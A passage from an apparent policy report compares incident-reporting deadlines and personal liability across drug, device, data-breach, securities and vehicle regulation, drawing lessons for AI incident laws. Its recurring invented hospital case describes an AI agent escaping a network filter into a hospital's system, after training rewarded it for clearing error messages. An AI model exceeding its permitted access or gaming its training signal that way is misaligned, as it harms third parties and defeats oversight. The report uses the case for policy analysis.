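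The remaining 15.5% of reports, 685,094 in all, had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group counted these as late when it announced that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, although some of them may have been on time. The study showed that 600,497 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates. The late share of all reports is 13.5% if every undated report was on time and 29% if every one was late.

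Unlike the drug study, this one did not find that reports of deaths were later than others:

| Type of event | Reports | Shown to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

These shares do not account for differences between manufacturers or missing dates. MedTech Dive also notes that manufacturers often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky class. Together, the two studies do not establish that companies generally delay reporting the most serious events.

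Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, and manufacturers often sent many of their late reports in a single month. In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart takes this as a sign that manufacturers "might be sitting on this information", though perhaps not for sinister reasons.

Becton Dickinson, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, gave a different explanation. It said that after an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed two million service records dating back to 2018 and reported the events it found. If that is accurate, a manufacturer that searches its old records will look worse in these statistics than one that never does. The same would apply to AI developers that checked their old tests after the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator that punished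 every late report equally would discourage such searches.

Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send warning letters, take action against repeat offenders and make the date on which a manufacturer learned of an event a mandatory field. The database does not identify the most urgent reports, which are due within five working days, so outsiders cannot check whether manufacturers meet that deadline.

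California's AI law has a similar flaw. Its deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the report only has to include the date of the incident itself, so regulators can't tell from the required contents whether a report was on time.

### Urgent trial reports with little new information

A report can arrive on time and still be uninformative. Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016) reviewed the 7-day and 15-day reports that companies send during clinical trials in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*. The FDA office that handles cancer and blood drugs received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year between 2006 and 2014. The researchers, who worked at the FDA, randomly selected 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative.

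A trial reaction qualifies for an urgent report if it is serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug. According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), 54% of the 160 sampled reports described side effects already listed in the drug's documentation. Only 38 met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events the researchers regarded as anticipated. In a cancer trial, for instance, some patients will get worse because of the cancer, whatever drug they take.

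Given the sample size, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be from 9% to 20%. It could also be higher in fields where patients are less ill. The study did not look for reactions that companies failed to report, or measure whether the uninformative reports delayed the discovery of a dangerous drug.

The FDA had already tried to reduce the number of uninformative reports by revising its definitions in a September 2010 rule, *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products*. The agency told companies to report a reaction only when there was a reasonable possibility that the drug had caused it, and to look for patterns across patients when a single case was not enough to judge. One heart attack among elderly patients reveals little about a drug, but 12 among those taking it and three among those taking a placebo would be worth reporting.

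Jarow and colleagues found that the number of urgent reports per experimental drug per year rose slightly after the rule. They blamed differences between countries' rules, unclear thresholds for reporting patterns, and companies' fear of liability. That fear fits Takáts's model of over-reporting, because under the new definitions a company still risks more by leaving out a report than by sending a pointless one.

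The FDA then spent more than a decade revising its advice. It issued guidance in 2012 and further drafts in 2015 and 2021. In March 2024, it finalised a plan to receive certain trial reports through its electronic database of side effects (RAPS, 2024). According to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*, the agency hoped a standard electronic format would make uninformative reports easier to identify.

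The FDA published its final guidance in December 2025. According to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), it explains which events should not trigger a report as well as which should. FDA (2025) also changed its advice on looking for patterns, so companies less often need to reveal which patients are taking the drug and which are taking a placebo. The guidance is not binding, and no study has yet shown whether it reduces the number of uninformative reports.

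AI regulators could avoid some of this by auditing a random sample of reports each year. Jarow and colleagues needed only 160 reports to find that most were uninformative despite a rule intended to improve their quality.

### Data breach notices and the 72-hour deadline

European data protection authorities receive far more late notices than they punish. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's 72-hour deadline after leaving the EU, and organisations there missed it in 37% (about 12,000) of the 32,541 breaches they reported between 2019 and about the end of 2022. Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO* also reports that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued no fines for lateness in that period.

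Some of those notices were lawful because the deadline applies only "where feasible", and others only appear late because the ICO (2024) enters midnight when an organisation gives the date it discovered a breach but not the time. A company that discovered a breach at 5 p.m. on Monday and reported it at 10 a.m. on Thursday took 65 hours, but the database could show 82. The ICO also moves some cases to a separate system, so its figures may omit some of the largest breaches.

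Later figures are similar. British organisations met the deadline for 62% of incidents in the first quarter of 2024, according to Fieldings Porter's *ICO statistics on data security incidents*. Manx News (2026) reported that the share on the Isle of Man fell from 92% to 70% in one quarter. The later quarter had only 47 breaches, so a drop of that size amounts to about ten notices.

Most of these breaches are minor. Half of the 6,521 notices Ireland received in 2025 were about correspondence sent to the wrong recipient, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. An organisation can fully describe a misdirected letter within an hour. The overall on-time rate is therefore a poor guide to how promptly organisations report complicated intrusions, which are more like AI incidents.

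Authorities elsewhere in Europe have fined organisations for late notices, though rarely. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The Irish authority fined the University of Limerick €98,000 for security failures and delayed notices, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

Ireland's 2020 decision against Twitter is more useful for AI law because it concerned when the reporting deadline starts to run. Twitter's Irish company was responsible for European users' data, but its American parent handled the investigation of a software bug. The parent told the Irish company on 7 January 2019, and the Irish company notified the regulator the next day. The regulator still fined the Irish company €450,000, partly because it should have known by 3 January and had missed the deadline through a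 failure in the group's procedures. A team at an AI company could also know of an incident days before the people responsible for reporting it.

Regulators can also fine a company for an incomplete notice. Ireland fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 over a 2018 breach of Facebook accounts, including €8 million for leaving required information out of its notice and €3 million for poor records of the breach. France sanctioned the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile in January 2026 partly because their notices to customers were imprecise. Mondaq's *CNIL sanctions Free Mobile and Free for various breaches of the GDPR* covers the case.

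### Prompt but vague filings to the SEC

Listed American companies have often told investors about cyberattacks quickly but without much detail. In a 2024 analysis of filings from roughly the first year of the SEC's disclosure rule, the law firm Paul Hastings found that companies made 78% of disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident. Fewer than 10% of disclosures described the incident's material impact. The analysis could not include companies that decided an incident was immaterial and filed nothing.

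Two early filings show how much the timing can vary. Microsoft detected Russian state hackers in its email system on 12 January 2024 and filed a notice a week later. In March it amended the notice to disclose that the hackers had reached some of its source code. Hewlett Packard Enterprise learned on 12 December 2023 that the same group had been in its email and did not file its notice until six weeks later. When it filed, it had still not decided that the incident was likely to be material, so the four-day filing period had not started.

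Both companies used the section of the form intended for material incidents before deciding that their incidents were material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different section for incidents that were immaterial or still under assessment. Anyone who counts only filings in the material-incident section could therefore mistake this change in filing practice for a change in the number of serious attacks.

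In October 2024 four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC penalties of between $990,000 and $4 million each over misleading descriptions of intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hack. One of them, Unisys, had described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already stolen its data. The statements predated the disclosure rule, so the cases do not show how strictly the SEC will enforce the four-day deadline.

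### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The longest-running reporting deadline for anything like a modern AI system applies to cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, or driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Driver assistance systems steer and control speed while a human supervises, whereas automated driving systems drive without a human's constant attention.

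A company must report a qualifying crash it learns of if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It does not have to decide what caused the crash. Under the original order, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. They had to update the report on the tenth day. Operators of automated driving systems reported less serious crashes monthly.

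Starting in June 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also narrowed the order, for example by no longer requiring a report on a driver assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing.

Two months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving numerous reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis, much like the late reports about medical devices. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to examine why the reports were late, whether any were still missing, and whether those Tesla had filed were complete.

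The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA cannot show which company's cars are safest. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance that were reported in the first ten months. But Tesla's cars automatically send it crash data, while many other manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer, lawyer or police officer tells them. NHTSA does not publish the number of miles driven with each system, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Several companies may report the same crash, the agency does not verify every detail, and companies can ask it to withhold their descriptions as confidential business information.

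For the same reason, an AI developer that monitors its agents closely would look worse than a careless competitor. Regulators could correct for this by asking each developer how many agent tests it ran and what share it monitored.

### Cruise's incomplete reports in 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

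Cruise met NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Staff played or tried to play a video that showed it, but they had connection problems and did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

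Cruise's written reports also left out the dragging, both in the first report to NHTSA on 3 October and in the ten-day update. California's regulator received the full video on 13 October, after learning of it from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

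A study of late filings would have counted Cruise's first report as a success because it was on time, even though it was incomplete. The short deadline did not cause the omission, since Cruise knew the missing fact when it filed and left it out again nine days later. Extending the deadline to 15 days would not have given the company more reason to disclose it.

The one-day deadline made it easier to prove what had happened because it produced a written account that investigators could compare with what employees knew that morning. Investigators also had video from the car, which the company could not easily reinterpret. Preserved logs could serve the same purpose for an AI agent, but most AI incidents would not happen on a public street or involve a victim and a police report, so the authorities would be less likely to notice that something was missing from a company's account.

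### Failures of AI medical devices

The FDA's device database appears to capture few failures of medical software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* searched the reports from 2015 to 2019 for software-only devices, such as programs that analyse scans. It found 215 among 5.1 million reports, about one in 24,000. The search left out software built into physical devices, and there were far fewer software-only devices than syringes or pumps, so the number does not show what share of software failures went unreported.

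Software failures can be hard to recognise. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but if a program misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and the error may go unnoticed for months. Even once it is found, the hospital may treat it as the doctor's mistake.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. It found that many fields were empty and the rest were often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also did not cover the risks that the study describes as most significant, such as training and testing a device on data that does not represent the patients it will be used on.

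Individual reports are poorly suited to detecting that kind of risk. Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer misses 5% of cancers on light skin and 15% on dark skin because its developer trained it mainly on pictures of light skin. Each missed cancer looks like an isolated error. Someone can find the fault only by comparing error rates between the two groups, which requires data on all the patients the program examined.

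The database's categories are also crude. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into the 27 broad types of device problem that regulators use internationally. Only one concerns software, and it covers both ordinary programs and AI, so a screen that freezes and a model that misreads a scan can fall into the same category. *A general framework* proposes improving the database for AI devices and developing ways to monitor them that do not depend on reports of single events.

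### Unreported events and the effect of a different deadline

Filing records can reveal late reports and empty fields, but not events that nobody reported. In medicine, independent sources suggest that most side effects go unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%. Many of those cases never reached a drug company, so they do not show that companies broke the law. But the drug makers' 90% punctuality applies only to reactions that somebody reported.

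Even when someone reports a drug reaction, most of the delay may come before the legal deadline starts. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time between the start of a reaction and the FDA's receipt of a report. For previously unknown reactions to three drugs, the median was between 173 and 328 days. After the FDA issued warnings, it fell to between 16 and 87 days. A company could meet its 15-day deadline every time and barely reduce the delays seen before the warnings. This drop suggests that telling people what to look for can save more time than shortening the deadline, although the comparison covers only three drugs.

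Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, warns in *Six ans de RGPD au Luxembourg* that the breach notices it receives do not represent the true number of breaches. Large companies are over-represented, especially in heavily regulated industries such as banking, because they have more staff and better procedures. A small AI developer might likewise file few reports because it has few incidents or because nobody there is looking for them.

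The effect of a different deadline is also hard to judge. Computer Weekly reported on 182 breaches that British organisations disclosed to the ICO in the year before the GDPR took effect. The organisations waited an average of three weeks after discovering a breach to report it, and fewer than a quarter of the reports came within 72 hours. From 2019 to 2022, 63% of notices came within that time.

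Some of that improvement probably came from the deadline, but the GDPR also introduced much larger fines and a general legal duty to report, which most British organisations had not had before. It also brought in thousands of notices about minor mistakes, which are quick to report. The comparison is some evidence that a mandatory deadline speeds up reporting, but it cannot show whether 24 hours or five days would have worked better than 72 hours.

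A regulator could learn more by changing only the deadline. NHTSA missed that opportunity in 2025, when it both lengthened its deadline for serious crashes and narrowed which crashes companies must report. The EU would miss it too if it adopted the proposal to extend the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and require notices only for high-risk breaches.

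## Individuals punished for late or missing reports

When a company pays a fine for a late report, the person who decided to wait may lose nothing. Some laws therefore allow penalties for individuals as well, and some prosecutors seek them. A person can be liable for the failure itself, for reporting it late or not at all, or for concealing it or lying about it.

In the invented hospital case, an engineer who carelessly misconfigured the network filter might be liable for the failure. A safety director who knew by day 3 that the agent had entered the hospital's system and let the deadline pass would be liable for the delay. If the director told the hospital that a power cut had stopped its reminders, the director would be concealing the incident, even if the report to the authority went out on time.

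### Uber's concealed data breach

When Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating an earlier theft of Uber drivers' data. Sullivan helped run the company's response and testified about how it encrypted data. In October 2016, hackers broke in by much the same method as before and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

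Uber did not tell the FTC. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *USA v. Sullivan* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), Sullivan and some of his staff instead had Uber pay the hackers $100,000. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although some of the stolen data had not been. When a new chief executive arrived in autumn 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

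In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of "misprision", which means concealing a felony committed by someone else, in this case the hackers' theft. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

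In an application to the Supreme Court, Sullivan (2026) said he had protected drivers' data from public exposure. His lawyers had also argued on appeal that he could not be guilty of withholding information unless he personally had a duty to disclose it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because Uber had to answer the FTC's formal questions, and it was a crime for Sullivan to wilfully cause Uber to withhold the answers. An employee with no duty to report can therefore commit a crime by wilfully preventing the company from meeting its duty to report.

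Prosecutors charged Sullivan with obstruction, not with failing to prevent the breach or missing a deadline. The obstruction charge would have had little basis if he had paid the hackers and told the FTC about it that week.

### Gree's unreported fires

The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous products "immediately". The regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), takes this to mean within 24 hours of having enough information. A company unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for up to 10 working days, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). Directors, officers and agents who knowingly and wilfully breach the duty face up to five years in prison.

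Simon Chu and Charley Loh ran and partly owned two Californian companies that sold dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Simon Chu and Charley Loh* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2019), they saw a customer's video of a burning dehumidifier on 26 July 2012. In August, Chu tested the plastic and found that it would burn. On 19 September, a Gree manager told both men that the machines could overheat and catch fire, and recommended delaying any recall for six to nine months to protect sales.

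Later that month, Loh wrote to the head of Gree that he would tell the CPSC himself if Gree's management would not. He called the matter "super urgent and important". But the CPSC did not receive the first report until 14 March 2013, 176 days after the September meeting, and it left out the defects. A second report on 30 April called the dehumidifiers "safe for use as intended".

The two companies sold 285,596 more dehumidifiers between January and April 2013, according to the *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). The recall began in September, and investigators eventually linked the recalled models to more than 450 fires.

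In November 2023, a jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. On 16 June 2025, a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Prosecutors had asked for 10 years, and the defence for probation. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

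Failing to report was a separate crime in this case, but deceit had a large effect on the sentences. US judges start from guidelines that give each offence a numerical level. A regulatory offence under the consumer safety law starts at level 6, where the recommended sentence for a first offender is at most six months. Because Chu and Loh had also committed fraud, the judge applied the fraud guideline, which added 20 levels for the financial loss alone. At level 26, the recommended range is 63 to 78 months. The judge made other adjustments and imposed shorter terms, but an executive who reported just as late without deceiving anyone would have started from a far lower range.

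The Gree companies separately paid a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016 and agreed to a $91 million criminal settlement in 2021. A later prosecution for failure to report targeted only a company, Royal Sovereign. It sold defective air conditioners and was fined $8 million, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

### Olympus's missing follow-up report

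In early 2012, about 22 patients at a hospital in the Netherlands caught a bacterial infection connected to an Olympus duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass into the small intestine. Olympus sent the FDA an initial report. That summer, an independent expert told the company that the tip of the scope had cracks and crevices that could harbour bacteria. US rules required Olympus to file a supplemental report with this new information, but it did not.

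Hisao Yabe headed Olympus's quality division in Japan and was responsible for the company's US incident reports. He pleaded guilty in December 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes* states that he admitted knowing the reports had to be filed and being involved in the failure to file them.

Yabe's formal offence was distributing a "misbranded" device, because US law treats a device as misbranded when its maker has not filed a required report about it. Prosecutors charged the misdemeanour version, which requires no proof of intent and carries up to one year in prison. He received a year's probation and a $5,000 fine, according to Medtech Insight's *No Prison Time For Former Olympus Exec In Scope Case*. Olympus paid $85 million.

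Of these cases, Yabe's comes closest to punishment for a missing report alone. It also shows that an executive can be punished for suppressing a follow-up report even after an initial report has been filed. California's AI law makes follow-up reports optional, so the same omission would not breach it.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds' security chief

In December 2020, the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates and used it to enter customers' networks. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The case was civil, so Brown risked fines and a ban on serving as an officer of a listed company, but not prison.

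The SEC's claims touched on all three kinds of liability. The SEC treated weak security as a breach of the rules on internal accounting controls, which came close to punishing the failure itself. It argued that SolarWinds had misclassified two earlier incidents at customers and that, as a result, the executives responsible for disclosure did not hear of them in time. It also accused the company and Brown of fraud for overstating SolarWinds' security before the attack and playing down the attack afterwards.

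In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claim about the first public notice of the attack partly because SolarWinds had written the notice early in its investigation. Only the fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website survived. The SEC dropped those on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had misled investors.

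| Person | Failure itself | Late or missing report | Concealment or lying | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, Uber | Not charged | Not charged | Convicted of obstruction and misprision | Three years' probation and $50,000 fine; Supreme Court refused review in June 2026 |
| Chu and Loh, Gree | Not charged | Convicted | Convicted of conspiracy to defraud the United States; acquitted of wire fraud | 38 and 40 months in prison and fines of $5,000 and $12,000; both appealed |
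| Yabe, Olympus | Not charged | Pleaded guilty, as misbranding | Not charged | One year's probation and $5,000 fine |
| Brown, SolarWinds | Accounting-controls claim dismissed | Claim about escalating incidents dismissed | Most claims dismissed; SEC dropped the rest | No penalty |

### Managers' liability in Europe and China

NIS2, the EU directive with the 24-hour early warning, requires a company's management body to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures. Under Article 20, national law must make it possible to hold the managers liable if the company breaches its security duties. That article does not mention the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate article. Article 32 covers the whole directive, including the reporting deadlines. It requires that people who represent or control an essential company have the power to make it comply, and that they can be held liable if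 they neglect their duty to do so.

The directive does not set a fine for these people or say whom they must pay. Germany's version, in force since December 2025, makes managers who neglect their security duties liable to their own company for the resulting damage. A manager there might therefore pay only if the company, or an administrator after a bankruptcy, pursued the claim.

For the most important companies, authorities can also seek a temporary ban on a chief executive, but only after other measures have failed and the company has missed a deadline to correct the problem. A single late report is therefore unlikely to lead to a ban. Under NIS2, reporting an incident also does not in itself increase a company's liability.

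Under China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and most other network operators have four. They may send an incomplete report and add the cause later. If a late, omitted, false or concealed report leads to major harm, the authorities punish both the operator and the responsible individuals more heavily. Under amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026, directly responsible staff can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in the most serious cases.

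The Chinese measures also let the authorities reduce or waive the liability of both the operator and the individuals if the operator had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time. This goes further than NIS2, because a prompt report can reduce the punishment for the incident itself. But a late report gets no such leniency and can bring the same heavier punishment as a false one, so a manager who has missed the four-hour deadline has little legal reason to tell the truth afterwards.

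### US state AI laws

California's and New York's AI laws impose fines on developers, but neither penalizes an executive who files a report late or decides not to file it. Illinois's similar law appears to take the same approach. Where California's law addresses individuals, it mainly protects them by barring developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic risk.

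Prosecutors would also struggle to convict somebody of Sullivan's crimes for hiding an AI incident from California's Office of Emergency Services. The obstruction law they used against him covers proceedings before federal agencies, not state ones. Misprision requires that somebody has committed a federal felony. If an AI agent breaks into a server without any person intending it to, there may be no felony to conceal, because the main US computer crime law punishes intentional access. Courts have not settled how that law applies to AI agents.

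The state AI laws do not punish executives personally for reporting late. An AI executive in the United States who lied to federal investigators or investors could still be charged under general laws on fraud and false statements, and could go to prison.

### The argument for personal liability

Supporters of personal liability argue that it gets reports filed sooner because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, whereas a company can treat a fine as a cost of business. This works only if the person liable knows about the incident, has the authority to report it, expects the authorities to find out, and fears the punishment for silence more than the consequences of disclosure.

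The first difficulty is that the person responsible for reporting may never hear of an incident. In the experiments on blame, workers often hid mistakes from their managers. A manager who could go to prison for what they know may also stop asking questions. The law can respond by punishing people for what they should have known, or by naming one person as responsible for reports, as EU drug law does. That person then has a reason to build a system that informs them of incidents quickly. These rules work well against deliberate ignorance, but they do little for an engineer who is afraid of being blamed.

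The person responsible for reporting often lacks authority too. A security chief may know of an incident within hours but need approval from the chief executive, or from lawyers who control the investigation. A subordinate can then be held personally liable for a superior's decision. Sullivan told Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed their agreement, and prosecutors never charged Kalanick. NIS2 addresses this problem by requiring that the responsible person have the power to ensure compliance. Under the reasoning in Sullivan's case, prosecutors can also pursue anyone who blocks a report to a federal agency, whatever that person's formal duties. Loh had both the knowledge and the authority to report. He was the chief executive, and he had written that he would report the fires himself.

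The third premise, that people expect detection, looks weak for an incident without an outside victim. Uber's breach stayed secret for more than a year and came out only after the company changed chief executives. Congress made wilful failure to report dangerous products a felony in 2008, but prosecutors did not charge any executive with it until 2019, so in 2012 Chu and Loh could reasonably have thought the risk was close to zero. Supporters can reply that executives rarely conceal an incident alone, and that each helper is a possible witness. This would apply to a large AI company where dozens of people can read the logs, but much less to a test that two engineers ran over a weekend, unless the law also required the company to keep the logs.

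The last premise depends on the size and kind of punishment. Suppose a safety director expects to lose a $400,000 bonus by reporting an incident, and has a 10% chance of being caught if they stay silent. A personal fine would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh the bonus. Actual fines are far smaller. Chu and Loh received company bonuses of more than $6 million for their dehumidifier work and were fined a total of $17,000. Prison is a stronger deterrent, since few executives would accept even a 10% chance of three years in prison to keep a bonus.

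But the threat of prison can also make a late report less likely. Under a 72-hour deadline, anyone who reports on day 4 admits an offence. If the punishment is the same for a day's delay as for a year's, someone who has just missed the deadline does best to stay silent and hope nobody finds out. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the penalty grow with each week of delay and sharply reducing it for anyone who comes forward before the authorities find out. Kaplow and Shavell's model of confession supports such a reduction. China offers leniency for timely reports, but not for late ones made before the authorities find out.

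### Why court cases cannot measure deterrence

The Gree case shows that the threat of punishment can fail to make people report on time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Chu and Loh discussed their potential criminal liability in 2012, and their lawyer warned them that they had to report, but they still delayed.

Criminal courts, however, see only people the law did not deter. An executive who reads about Chu's prison sentence and promptly reports a fault never appears in court. If 1,000 executives each learned of a dangerous fault and prosecutors had enough staff for only two cases a year, there would be two prosecutions whether the law persuaded 990 of the executives to report or none of them.

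In the Gree case, prosecutors argued that prison sentences would deter others because companies in the industry watch their competitors. They cited messages in which Loh and his associates shared news of product recalls. The messages suggest that executives pay attention to what the regulator does, but not that they report sooner.

Researchers would need to compare reporting times before and after a change that affected only individuals. The 2008 amendments to the consumer safety law are unsuitable because they also raised the maximum civil penalty for a company from less than $2 million to $15 million. NIS2 is better suited because EU countries adopted it at different times and with different rules for managers. But it introduced managers' liability together with new deadlines and larger company fines, so a study would have to compare countries that treat managers differently but are otherwise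 similar.

Most of the cases involve deceit, so they are also a poor guide to how a strict personal deadline would work. Sullivan misled the FTC, and Chu and Loh sent the CPSC a false report. Yabe's prosecutors did not have to prove deceit, but he had left out an expert's warning for much longer than a few days. None of these defendants had filed an honest report a week late, so the prosecutions have not tested the approach of an AI law that threatened executives with prison for missing a 72-hour deadline.

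## Investigations kept confidential by lawyers

A company that fears a lawsuit can put lawyers in charge of investigating an incident and then lawfully refuse to hand over much of what the investigators find. Unlike Uber, which hid an incident illegally, such a company may report on time and make no false statements, yet leave out the cause of the failure.

### What legal privilege covers

Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain confidential material from courts and regulators. In the United States it takes two forms. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. It extends to outside experts the lawyer needs to give that advice, such as a firm that analyses computer break-ins. Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their experts prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.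 A court can override this protection if the other side has a substantial need for the document and cannot get equivalent information elsewhere.

Facts are not privileged. If an engineer writes to a lawyer that an AI agent got past a network filter at 3 a.m., the company can withhold the message, but the engineer must still answer truthfully if a plaintiff's lawyer questions them under oath about when the agent got out. Ordinary computer logs are not privileged either, but plaintiffs may be unable to get the expert's explanation of which entries matter and why the safeguards failed.

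Companies also find it hard to withhold records from before an incident, because routine testing is not preparation for a lawsuit. Plaintiffs could therefore usually obtain the results of an AI developer's ordinary safety tests, but they might not be able to obtain results from tests that the developer reran after an incident at its lawyers' request. In the invented hospital case, lawyers could easily argue that the reruns that revealed the cause were privileged.

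### How an investigation goes off the record

*Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a guide by the US law firm Shumaker, describes the usual method of keeping an investigation confidential. The company calls outside lawyers as soon as it detects an incident. The lawyers hire the technical investigators under a contract written for that incident, and the company pays from its legal budget if it can. The investigators report to the lawyers, who put their legal analysis in memos for a few executives and discuss the most sensitive points aloud. Other managers get separate summaries. Shumaker says the goal is not to hide adverse facts, and it tells companies to preserve relevant material.

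In the most extreme version of this approach, the developer in the hospital case would phone a law firm on day 0, and the law firm would hire the investigators. By day 15 the investigators would have found the faulty filter and the four earlier escapes, and would tell the lawyers about them on a video call. On day 60 they would explain, again only orally, that the developer's training had rewarded the agent for clearing error messages. The lawyers would then write a two-page summary for outsiders, saying that a misconfigured filter had let an agent reach another organisation's system and that the company had fixed the filter.

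Every sentence in the summary would be true, but another developer that trained its agents the same way would not learn from it that it had the same problem. Once the engineers on the call had left, the first developer might also forget the cause.

### Interviews with lawyers and investigators

The best evidence on how lawyers run these investigations comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. They contacted the ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 insurers' lists of approved lawyers, as well as other well-known specialists and people their interviewees recommended.

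None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer recalled that about 75% of investigations produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and said at least 75% now did not.

When lawyers do allow a report, they usually help write it. One asked investigators for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. One explained that if a report lists nine repairs and the client makes only three, a later attack through one of the remaining weaknesses could make the client look negligent.

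Lawyers were less willing to commission a report when the client's security had been very poor, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written up. Suppose that 100 companies suffer attacks, half of them through gross carelessness, and that 10% of the careless companies and 60% of the others produce a report. A regulator that collected all 35 reports would find carelessness in only five of them, or 14%, even though it caused half of the attacks.

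Investigators said that without a written report, a company's IT staff could not check months later whether they had made the recommended repairs, or show managers an expert's advice when asking for money. One said that a client who had to block 7,000 internet addresses needed the list in writing. Many of the lawyers thought oral advice was enough, but some disagreed.

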